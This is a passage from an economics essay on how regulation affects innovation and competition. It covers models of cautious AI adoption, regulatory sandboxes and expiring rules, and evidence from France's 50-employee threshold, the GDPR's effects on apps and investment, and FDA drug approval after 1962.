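- In every sector, the damage after a disaster is at least as large as what the new technology produces there.
- People learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

If the new technology suits all sectors equally, a sector should switch when

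N − O > μλη × [O ÷ (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − gₙ)]

- N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, which grow at the rates gₙ and gₒ.
- μ is the chance that the technology is dangerous, given that no disaster has happened yet.
- λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if the technology is dangerous.
- η is the chance that the sector could not switch back.
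- δ is the damage per dollar of the new technology's output.
- ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the planner marks down future gains and losses.

The left side is what the sector gains from a year's use. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology, which consists of the permanent loss of the old technology's output and the net damage the new one would go on causing forever.

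Faster improvement raises both the gain given up by postponing adoption and the cost of a permanent net loss, but it can raise the cost of the loss more. A net loss that starts at $1 a year, grows by 2.6 percent a year and is discounted at 4 percent costs 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about $71, in today's money. If it grows by 3.8 percent, it costs $500. Postponing adoption for a year gives up only one year's gain.

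In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. With these numbers, their formula gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

| Year | Chance that the technology is dangerous | If it improves 2.6% a year | If it improves 3.8% a year |
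|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

The faster technology is slightly ahead at first, because its benefits arrive sooner, but it then falls far behind. This is partly because 3.8 percent is so close to the 4 percent discount rate that the distant future counts for a great deal. The result reverses in sectors where the damage is small enough that the technology would still produce more than it destroys after a disaster. There, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The model therefore supports caution about dangerous uses, but not a 60-year wait for low-risk ones such as scheduling meetings. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right values for these numbers.

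In this model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so that sector might adopt early when it should be among the last. A uniform tax on the technology slows every sector without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that it is always better to have some rule that changes the order by keeping the most dangerous sectors out until a set date than to leave firms unregulated.

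To apply such a rule, officials need only a rough idea of which sectors are most dangerous, which is less than Hayek feared they would need. But like Korinek and Stiglitz's model, this model leaves out competition, and keeping a new technology out of a sector also protects the firms that use the old one.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In both the school example and Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people discover the danger without using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only through use. If the schools have to learn by doing, a country that waits five years learns nothing from the wait and still faces a 20 percent chance of harm, and a single period of use is worth $2 billion.

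| | Schools can drop the tutor | Schools cannot drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Wait, if research alone reveals the harm | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Wait, if only use reveals the harm | $2 billion | $2 billion |

Even a pessimistic government may have reason to try a technology that it can withdraw. If the chance of harm rises to 30 percent, using the tutor for one period loses $2 billion on average. If the harm can be discovered only through use, adopting now still gains $5 billion on average over the two periods, because the country has a 70 percent chance of discovering that the tutor is safe and gaining $10 billion from it in the second period. A country that waited would learn nothing and never adopt it. But if research could show whether the tutor is safe, waiting would be worth $7 billion and would be the better choice.

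When schools cannot drop the tutor once they adopt it, and can discover its harms only through use, the best choice is for only some schools to adopt it at first. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology. At the original 20 percent risk, the country does best to start with two-thirds of its schools, for an expected gain of about $4.7 billion. The remaining third can stay out if the harm appears.

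Gans offers a way to tell where each kind of learning applies. Tests before release work well when a product behaves in the world as it did in the test, as physical products often do, but less well when the effects depend on how people change their behaviour. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone uses it.

Many effects on workers appear only once a technology is widely used. Suppose three hospitals test a tool that lets new nurses perform like experienced ones. Experienced nurses' pay would probably not fall during the trial, because those hospitals still compete for staff with hundreds of others. It might fall once most hospitals had the tool, and by then hospitals might have stopped training nurses the old way. This is the hardest case in the models, because people learn about the harm only from wide use and cannot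 easily reverse it.

### Staged rollouts and sandboxes

A staged rollout starts with a few users and expands if nothing goes wrong. In the school example, suppose a trial in 5 percent of schools were enough to reveal the harm. Even if those schools could never drop the tutor, the plan would be worth $7.8 billion, almost as much as waiting for perfect research. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends such small experiments over a pause in AI development. They are a good way to find out whether pupils learn less or nurses spend more time typing, but they will not reveal much about wages across a whole profession.

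A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial for selected firms. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator either release an AI system at once or send it to a sandbox, then release or withdraw it based on the results. In the model, this approach produces the best outcome for society, but taxes on harm do not, partly because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each of them expects.

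Real sandboxes have mostly had a different purpose. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016 to help financial start-ups test products and understand rules written for banks. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025), there is little research on how well sandboxes work. Some studies have found that investment in financial start-ups rises where a regulator opens one. This is some evidence that sandboxes help, but regulators may tend to open them where the industry is already growing.

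Evidence on competition is weaker. Policymakers surveyed by the World Bank gave mixed answers about whether sandboxes had increased competition. One reason is that running a sandbox takes a lot of staff time, so regulators can admit only a few firms. Those firms get free advice from the people who enforce the rules, while a start-up that is turned away must compete with them and pay its own lawyers. Ahern notes that advice centres open to everyone may help far more small firms.

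The European Union's AI Act tries to correct this by giving small firms and start-ups priority in the national sandboxes it requires. But these sandboxes cannot relax the rules during a trial, and completing one does not give a firm a legal presumption that its product complies. Firms may also worry about revealing secrets. Ahern suggests that some will choose other ways of showing that they comply, so priority access may be of little benefit.

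### Rules that expire

A law with an expiry date lapses unless lawmakers vote to keep it, whereas most laws stay in force until lawmakers vote to repeal them. An expiry date suits a rule based on a guess about a technology's effects, provided that somebody gathers evidence before the vote. It also lets firms that benefit from the rule know when they must organise to defend it.

Opponents of regulation have also used time limits. Thierer (2025) urged Congress to temporarily hold off new AI rules (*How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). A 2025 budget bill then included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws aimed specifically at AI (R Street Institute, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, 2025). Congress dropped the ban from the final bill, but in January 2026 Americans for Prosperity asked for a temporary federal block on certain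 state AI laws (*Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*).

A pause on rules makes sense if people learn by doing and can reverse what they have done. If they cannot reverse it, schools, hospitals and employers may come to depend within ten years on systems that later prove harmful, which is the situation Collingridge warned about. A temporary pause may also become permanent. The R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’* reports that Thierer's model is a 1998 law that barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

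### Paying for alternatives

Time limits help only if there is an alternative to switch to. Gans cites nuclear power, where military requirements shaped the choice of reactor more than safety or efficiency did, and later work followed that choice. He suggests public funding for approaches to AI that the market neglects, so that regulators have a workable alternative if the dominant approach proves harmful. This is close to Croy's advice to keep several options in development. Officials would not need to know which technology will turn out best, but they would have to fund some research that may never be used, and keep funding it while the dominant technology still looks safe.

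## How compliance costs fall on small and new firms

A compliance cost that is the same for every firm is hardest on small ones, as in the invented example of the $3 million trial with nurses. Real compliance costs grow with a firm, but more slowly than its sales. MIT Sloan cites surveys that put the cost of complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, at from $1.7 million for small and midsize firms to $70 million for large ones. If a firm with $50 million in annual sales spends the lower amount and one with $10 billion spends the higher, compliance takes 3.4 percent of the smaller firm's sales and 0.7 percent of the larger firm's.

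### From higher fixed costs to fewer firms

A model that goes back to the nineteenth-century French mathematician Augustin Cournot shows what a fixed cost does to competition. All firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make. The more they make in total, the lower the price. With n firms in the market, each earns (a − c)² ÷ (b × (n + 1)²) a year before fixed costs. New firms enter until this only just covers the fixed cost F, which happens when

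n = (a − c) ÷ √(b × F) − 1

- a is the price at which customers would stop buying altogether.
- c is the cost of making one more unit.
- b is how far the price falls for each extra unit on sale.
- F is what each firm must spend every year however much it sells.

Let a − c be 100 and b be 1. If a rule raises the fixed cost from 100 to 400, the number of firms falls from nine to four and the markup (the price minus the cost of making a unit) doubles. The table compares this with a rule that instead adds 10 to the cost of every unit.

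| | Firms | Total output | Markup | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 9 | 90 | 10 | |
| Fixed cost rises from 100 to 400 | 4 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Each unit costs 10 more | 8 | 80 | 10 | 10 |

Customers pay the same higher price and buy the same amount under both rules, but the fixed cost removes five of the nine firms, while the cost per unit removes only one. An official who looked only at prices would think the two rules equally harmful.

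The fixed cost leaves customers worse off by 850 a year. Of this, 700 covers the industry's higher fixed costs, and the other 150 is the value of purchases that people no longer make. The rule is worth having if it prevents more than 850 of harm a year.

The model leaves out start-ups that enter with a better product than their rivals. Such a firm may be able to afford the 400. But if nobody can tell beforehand which newcomers have better products, the rule will keep out some of the better ones along with the rest.

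### Which established firms gain

Each of the four surviving firms sells twice as much as before at twice the markup but still makes no profit, because the extra income only covers the cost of complying with the rule. An established firm gains only if the rule raises its costs by less than it raises the costs of its rivals and potential entrants.

Suppose two of the nine firms already have legal departments, so the rule raises their fixed cost to 200 instead of 400. The market still settles at four firms, because a fifth would earn about 278, less than its fixed cost of 400. The two with legal departments make a profit of 200 each, and the other two break even. A grandfather clause that exempted the first two would raise their profit to 300 each. Firms sometimes lobby for such rules to burden their rivals.

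### The French fifty-employee threshold

Compliance costs can hold back innovation even when a law spares small firms. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched the tax records of 182,347 French firms with their patents from 1994 to 2007. The firms had between 10 and 100 employees when the records began.

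The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, then dips just below 50 employees. Above 50 it rises again, but less steeply. American and British data show no such flattening.

Firms near the threshold might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the law, so the researchers also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand grew. For example, a French company that already exported cars to China gained customers through no effort of its own when Chinese car buying boomed. Among roughly 20,600 exporting manufacturers, a 10 percent larger market led to about 1.1 percent more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees showed no such increase.

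Aghion and colleagues infer from the flatter slope above 50 employees that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profit. The tax takes a much larger share of the gain from growth when a firm is about to cross the threshold, because crossing it makes the firm's whole profit subject to the tax. Suppose a firm earns $100,000 from each of 13 products, and adding a fourteenth, which would earn the same, would take it past 50 employees. The rules would then cost it 2.6 percent of $1.4 million, or about $36,000, so it would keep about $64,000 of the gain. A firm already above the threshold would keep $97,400 from adding the same product.

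In the model, innovation varies with the square of the share the firm keeps. The bigger firm therefore innovates about 5 percent less than it would without the rules, and the firm just below the threshold innovates about 60 percent less.

For France as a whole, they estimate that the rules reduce innovation by 5.7 percent (5.4 percent in the abstract of their working paper), enough to lower annual growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The estimate is imprecise. When they allowed for statistical uncertainty about the size of the implicit tax, the middle half of the results ran from 1 to 10.5 percent. About four-fifths of the loss comes from existing firms innovating less, and only a tenth from fewer new firms. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about how the rules affect invention than about how they affect firms' ability to compete.

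The rules seem to have discouraged only minor inventions. Firms just below the threshold responded to new demand with fewer ordinary patents, but with no fewer of those that ended up in the most cited 10 percent. A firm that has to cross the threshold does better to do so with a big success that easily covers the cost of complying. Allowing for this difference between minor and major inventions lowers the estimated loss only slightly, to 5.3 percent.

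The rules also changed what kinds of technology firms invented. When demand grew, firms near the threshold became less likely to patent inventions unrelated to automation and more likely to patent labour-saving ones. A law that gives workers more say in their firms thus appears to have encouraged machines that let firms grow without hiring more workers.

Research on other labour laws gives mixed results. Aghion and colleagues cite a study that found innovation rose after Spain relaxed a rule based on firm size. They also cite American evidence that protection against dismissal increased innovation, perhaps because employees put more into new ideas when their employer cannot threaten them with dismissal. Their own estimate counts only the costs of the French rules, which they acknowledge may also give workers better insurance and build trust between staff and managers.

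### Europe's privacy law and the suppliers of websites

Economists have studied the GDPR more closely than most other rules on digital technology. The European Union adopted it in 2016 and has applied it since 25 May 2018. The law does not forbid any particular use of personal data, but a firm must have a legal ground, such as consent, for each use. The firm must also state its purpose in advance, let people see and delete their data, and keep records that show it complies. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide sales, whichever is more.

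Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation*, reviewed 31 studies and found modest gains in privacy, along with less start-up activity, higher market concentration and costs that fell more heavily on small firms. One study comparing firms around the world, summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that the regulation reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent without reducing their sales, and that smaller firms lost more.

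Concentration rose most clearly among the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites reduced their use of suppliers for European visitors by 15 percent. Websites that cut back tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew.

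Concentration can rise this way even if the leading firm gains no customers. Suppose three suppliers serve 50, 30 and 20 websites. If the second loses five and the third loses ten, total use falls by 15 percent and the leader's share rises from 50 to 59 percent. The sum of squared shares, the usual measure of concentration, rises by about 17 percent.

By the end of 2018 both changes had mostly disappeared, except among suppliers of advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Tracking of visitors also partly recovered. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review by Martin and von Grafenstein published in February 2026, cites a study of European news and media sites in which the average number of third-party cookies, small files that follow a visitor from site to site, fell from about 87 to 32 and then rose to 58. Martin and von Grafenstein think tracking recovered partly because regulators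 tolerated consent forms designed to make people click "agree". If so, these reversals are weak evidence of what strict enforcement would do. Concentration lasted longest where scrutiny was greatest, which suggests that stricter enforcement would make it last elsewhere.

The law also favours established firms because they can ask existing customers for consent to collect data, an advantage that has little to do with fixed costs. When one well-known company asked its customers for consent again, the share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57 to 72 percent, but only 3.5 percent let the company share their data with others. A new firm has no customers to ask and may depend on data that others collected. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a similar effect in California, where a privacy law that restricted trade in data helped voice-assistant makers that already had plenty of their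 own data.

### Did the law kill a third of all apps?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It reports that 2.8 million apps were on offer at the end of 2017 and that this number fell by almost a million, or about a third, within a year. The number of apps disappearing each quarter rose from about 100,000 to 600,000 around the time the GDPR took effect. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent.

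The apps that disappeared mattered little to most people, since together they accounted for only about 3 percent of all use. The researchers worry more about apps that never appeared. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a given time fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, because if they could, a costly rule would have stopped only the failures. The law would therefore have prevented successful apps as well as unsuccessful ones.

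"GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" estimates that in the long run users lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps. The loss is smaller than the 47 percent fall in new apps because people can often use another app instead. But the estimate assumes the missing apps are a random selection. If developers gave up mainly on their weaker ideas, users lost less.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 the company announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed old apps on a large scale for the first time. On a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the law applied, the Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the period after the law took effect, a similar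 share to the period before. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue, so a European law seems an unlikely reason for the store to lose a third of its apps.

The reply seriously weakens the claim about disappearing apps. Janßen and colleagues could not find a group of apps unaffected by the law. Of the apps by European developers, 42 percent disappeared in the following year, as did 38 to 50 percent of those from Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. They interpret this as evidence that the law affected developers everywhere, but the rates would also be similar if Google had removed old apps from every country.

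The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss because it also happened in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. New apps there averaged about 200,000 a quarter until mid-2017, then fell by half by late 2018. Developers may have been preparing for the law, but a crowded market in which most good ideas were taken could have caused the same decline. The best direct evidence is a survey of 650 German app developers who were still in business in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's demands and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to release a finished app. The law therefore stopped some apps, though probably far fewer than a third of those in the store.

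### Venture capital

American investors became more cautious about European start-ups after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* that the law reduced investment in young technology firms. In a later version of this research, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compare industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the law. In the data-dependent European industries, the number of funding rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19 percent relative to the others.

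Some of that fall occurred because Americans more often joined European investors as junior partners, which gave them access to people who knew the local rules, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of an earlier draft. The number of European deals led by Americans fell by 21 percent and the money in them by 13 percent, while investment by Europeans did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The American withdrawal also eased over time.

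Firms that dealt in data lost the most, as did those raising money for the first time. This matters for entry because a start-up with no track record depends on investors willing to take a risk on it. Two of the researchers had support from the Data Catalyst Institute, which has links to the technology industry, but the pattern is what one would expect if investors found the cost hard to judge from abroad.

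### What firms invented under the privacy law

Many German firms say the law hinders innovation. In a 2019 survey by ZEW, a German economic research institute, 35 percent said it had made innovation more complicated and fewer than 5 percent said it had made it easier. In yearly surveys since 2020 by Bitkom, an industry association, at least 56 percent of firms have reported innovation projects that failed, or never started, because of the law. Managers who dislike a rule may blame it for projects that would have failed anyway, so the surveys are better evidence of how common the complaint is than of how much innovation Europe lost.

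Martin and von Grafenstein cite an analysis of ZEW data up to 2020 that found no fall in total innovation. Firms earned 0.9 percent less from products new to the market but 1.8 percent more from products new only to the firm. Small and young firms accounted for most of the change.

The French threshold had the opposite effect, discouraging minor inventions but not major ones. The French rules penalise a firm for growing slightly, so a small improvement may not be worth making. The privacy law makes firms rework existing products, and some of that work counts as minor innovation even if customers gain little from it. It also makes new uses of data risky, because a regulator may later find them illegal. Regulation therefore does not consistently favour either minor or major inventions.

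The privacy law may also have slightly changed the direction of AI research. After 2017, European companies filed 1.6 percent more patents on AI methods that need little data and 1.5 percent fewer on methods that need a lot. Their total AI patents fell by 1.1 percent. The law also created a market for compliance software, but American firms came to dominate it.

Some defenders of regulation argue that good rules speed up innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that companies find well-designed ones helpful. A study of 11 large American financial companies offers some support. Those with more business in Europe invested more in AI, apparently because Europe's privacy law had forced them to put their data in order. But these firms are among the richest in the world, so the benefit may go mainly to established firms.

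### Does regulation explain why Europe lags?

In 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, blamed Europe's digital rules for its lag in AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disagrees in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), attributing America's lead to deeper features of its economy and legal system. Europe has smaller and more fragmented capital markets, harsher bankruptcy laws, less success in attracting foreign talent, and many national markets instead of a single one.

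The figures on capital support this. Venture investment in the decade to 2025 averaged 0.2 percent of economic output in the European Union and 0.7 percent in the United States, and Europe was already short of venture capital before the privacy law. Labour law probably belongs on the list too. The French study suggests that employment rules can hold back innovation across a whole economy, and those rules are much older than the data rules.

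Bradford's argument works well against the claim that the GDPR caused the whole gap. It works less well against studies that compare Europe with America before and after 2018, because a long-standing difference cannot explain a sudden change. In one such study, described by MIT Sloan, Demirer and three co-authors found that by 2020 European customers of a large cloud-computing company stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less processing than they would have if they had kept pace with American customers. They concluded that the law had made data 20 percent more expensive. A better objection to these studies is that something else changed at the same time. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated, which could explain much of the difference. They also find it implausible that manufacturers reduced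 their storage most, since software firms presumably hold more personal data.

The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Because Europe is short of capital, its start-ups rely on American investors, the group that pulled back. A country with plenty of local capital might pass the same law and lose fewer new firms. Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find little effect and rejected several of the best-known studies, but they still conclude that the law has on balance harmed innovation. They admit that most of the measured effects are small and that the estimates stop around 2021.

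### The benefits that the studies leave out

Nearly all this research measures costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the benefit of privacy does not appear in company accounts, so studies based on those accounts cannot measure it. The omission also affects politics, because firms can see the cost in their accounts and lobby against it, while few people lobby for a benefit that nobody has recorded.

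Some effects on privacy are visible. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), the share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive kind of data, such as location or contacts, fell from 57 to 47 percent, weighted by usage, though part of the decline had begun earlier. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, finds that websites, even those meant for visitors outside Europe, also used fewer trackers and shared less information among them.

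Some of the costs are also signs that the law worked. Almost all the German developers who had sold data to other companies reported lower income afterwards. If a law is meant to stop firms from selling people's data without their agreement, the closure of a firm that depended on such sales is partly a success. But it is a pure loss when a firm that handled data properly closes because it could not afford to prove it. Counts of apps and start-ups include both kinds of closure, and nobody has separated them.

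### Exempting small firms

Exempting small firms from a rule spares them the cost of complying, but it can discourage growth if the exemption ends abruptly at a certain size. Suppose a firm earns $10,000 a year per employee, and a rule that costs $60,000 a year applies once it has 50 employees. The firm earns $490,000 with 49 employees but only $440,000 with 50, and it needs 55 to earn $490,000 again. An owner who is unsure of reaching 55 may prefer to stop at 49.

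A gradual exemption avoids this. If the cost rose by $2,000 for each employee above 49, until it reached the full $60,000 at 79, each of them would still add $8,000 to profit. Payments are easy to phase in this way, but some duties, such as an audit, can't be divided. Lawmakers can instead apply different duties at different firm sizes, so that costs rise in several small steps rather than one large one. They can also give a growing firm several years to comply, so that it begins to pay when its sales are larger.

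Whether an exemption helps depends on the kind of cost. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, the French rules take a constant share of profit. A tax of 2.6 percent on every firm would reduce innovation by about 5 percent, slightly less than the 5.7 percent they estimate for the rules as they stand. Exempting small firms from such a burden therefore saves no innovation overall, because the threshold discourages so many firms just below it from innovating. An exemption from a fixed cost, however, may determine whether a small firm exists at all.

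The number of employees is also a poor measure of the harm a firm can do. A firm with five developers may hold data showing where a million people live. The GDPR exempts firms with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, but not if they handle personal data regularly, as nearly every firm does. In 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees and requiring firms below it to keep these records only for high-risk uses. This would exempt more firms and base the remaining duty on risk as well as size. AI laws also set thresholds, some based on computing power.

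Governments can also make a rule cheaper to follow without exempting anyone. The GDPR allows industries to write codes of conduct and firms to obtain certificates, both of which could save a small firm from interpreting the law alone, and it tells the authorities to consider the needs of small firms when approving these codes and certificates. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, the authorities made the procedures so complicated that hardly anyone has used them. Martin, a political scientist, would loosen the restrictions on using data, whereas von Grafenstein, a lawyer, thinks the text is already flexible enough and would clarify what it means. Clearer guidance would help small firms in particular, because large companies can already pay lawyers to settle doubtful points. It would also leave privacy protection intact and give no firm a reason to stay small.

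## How approval before sale changes who innovates

Premarket approval requires a firm to convince a regulator before its first sale, whereas a firm covered by a privacy law can start selling and correct its mistakes later. A firm seeking approval has to pay for the evidence before it earns anything, and it may never earn anything. The best evidence on how this affects innovators comes from medicine, where the United States has required approval for new drugs since 1938 and for many devices since 1976.

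### The American rules for drugs and devices

The 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to object, after which the company could start selling. In 1962 Congress removed the deadline and required companies to prove that a drug worked for the use they claimed. It also required them to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA and allowed them to advertise only the effects they had proved.

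Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the old law, but some doctors had received it for experimental use, and Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, count 12 American victims. The demand for proof that drugs work came instead from hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959 on companies that sold dubious drugs at high prices. Hooper and Henderson argue that the FDA has obstructed beneficial drugs for decades because of myths about its role in the thalidomide story.

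For devices, the rules depend on risk, as Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, explains:

| Class | Examples | What the maker must generally do |
|---|---|---|
| III (high risk) | Coronary stents | Obtain premarket approval, supported by clinical evidence |
| II (moderate risk) | Daily-wear soft contact lenses, formerly in Class III | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale |
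| I (low risk) | Hospital beds and ventilator tubing, formerly in Class II | Register with the FDA |

In a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, dealing with the FDA cost an average of $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device. It also delayed the launch of Class II devices by ten months. The companies reported their own costs and would gain from looser rules, so the true figures may be lower.

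### Delay, cost, uncertainty and trust

Delay reduces an innovator's total income because a patent runs from the date of filing, as *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* points out, so every month of review uses up a month of protection. Suppose a device could earn $20 million a year for the ten years left on its patent, and investors discount future income by 10 percent a year. The profits are worth about $123 million today. If approval takes two years, the firm loses the first two years' profits, and the rest are worth $88 million today. Longer waits are common. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, found that the main trials for 27 devices that met an unmet medical need took a median of three years.

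Testing is a fixed cost, like the one that cut the number of firms from nine to four in the earlier model, but here the firm also risks spending the money on a device that fails. If a trial costs $20 million and one device in four passes, each successful device must earn $80 million on average to cover the cost of trials. A company that runs twenty trials can expect about five successes. A start-up with one device has a 75 percent chance of losing everything, so it will find it harder to raise the money even if its device is just as good.

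A company may also be uncertain about how its product works in the body, or about what its application should contain. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* identifies lack of knowledge as a particular obstacle for start-ups. Research can reduce the scientific uncertainty, but only the regulator can tell companies what evidence it will accept.

Approval can give an innovator the trust of buyers who cannot judge a medicine for themselves. Suppose a drug costs $30 to make and is worth $100 to a patient if it works. If only half of new drugs work and nobody can tell which, patients will pay at most $50. With proof that the drug works, they would pay up to $100, and the maker's margin would rise from $20 to $70. With a million patients, that proof is worth $50 million to the maker. It should be worth most to a start-up, which has no reputation to offer instead.

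Buyers might doubt the verdict of a private tester paid by the seller. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, recognised that approval by a public body might therefore raise demand enough to increase the number of new drugs, but he concluded that the 1962 law had reduced the number.

### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, drugs based on a single compound that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Other new products, mostly combinations of existing drugs, fell from 298 a year to 94. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he measured how the number of new drugs varied with drug sales and spending on doctors between 1948 and 1962. Had that pattern continued, companies would have introduced about 41 new compounds a year, so he attributed the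 entire fall to the law.

The fall in new drugs would have done little harm if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors who had believed exaggerated claims would learn from experience and prescribe less, so he compared demand one year and four years after a drug's launch. For drugs launched before the law, demand barely fell. He estimated that one year's new drugs had brought patients $43 million of benefit in their first year, against $0.4 million wasted on drugs that did not work as claimed. He put the law's net cost to patients, including the lost benefit of drugs that never appeared, at $330 million to $400 million a year, roughly the same as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions. These figures leave out any effect on safety.

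He also checked whether hospitals, which often had expert committees to choose their drugs, had avoided the bad ones. Later sales suggested they had not. A year after launch, drugs from 1960 to 1962 made up 14 percent of sales in their categories outside hospitals but less than 6 percent inside. If the hospitals had been right to avoid them, the share outside should have fallen. Instead, it hardly changed, while the share inside hospitals doubled to about 12 percent within four years.

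### How much of the fall did the law cause?

The number of new compounds had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress passed the law. Peltzman's equation attributes that drop to changes in demand, but it leaves out anything that made drugs harder to discover.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, considered four other explanations for the decline in new drugs. Researchers might have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious. Better science might have led companies to test more thoroughly even if no law had required it. The fourth explanation, which the FDA initially gave, was that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. This fits the sales figures poorly, because drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 took 20 percent of the market, while those introduced from 1967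 to 1971 took 5.5 percent.

They compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from that of other causes. British companies worked with the same science and had experienced the same tragedy, but Britain did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its former level in the United States and to about a third in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened without the law, other causes tripled the research cost of a new drug and the law then doubled it. In their more detailed estimates, the law multiplied the cost by between 1.8 and 2.3.

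This comparison is better evidence than Peltzman's, and it implies that he blamed the law for too much. But the British figures cover only two years before 1962. British companies also sold drugs in the United States, so the American law may have raised their costs too. The comparison would then understate the law's effect.

The law probably also changed which drugs companies looked for. After 1962 they concentrated on bigger markets. The average category in which an important new drug appeared accounted for 3.5 percent of all prescriptions, up from 1.8 percent before. Peltzman suggested fixed costs as a possible reason. If a trial costs the same for a rare disease as for a common one, the rare disease is a worse investment, whether or not the FDA intends this.

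The FDA has since relaxed some of its demands. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the number of studies behind each new approval declined steadily after 2016, and that since 2017 the most common number has been one. This may bring drugs to patients sooner, but it also gives doctors less reason to trust an approval.

### Small and large drug companies

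*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990), which also uses Britain as the comparison, found that FDA rules devastated the research productivity of smaller American drug companies but reduced that of the largest only moderately. The largest companies gained more in sales from the reduced competition than they lost in research. Like the firms with legal departments in the earlier example, they profited from a rule because it burdened their rivals more.

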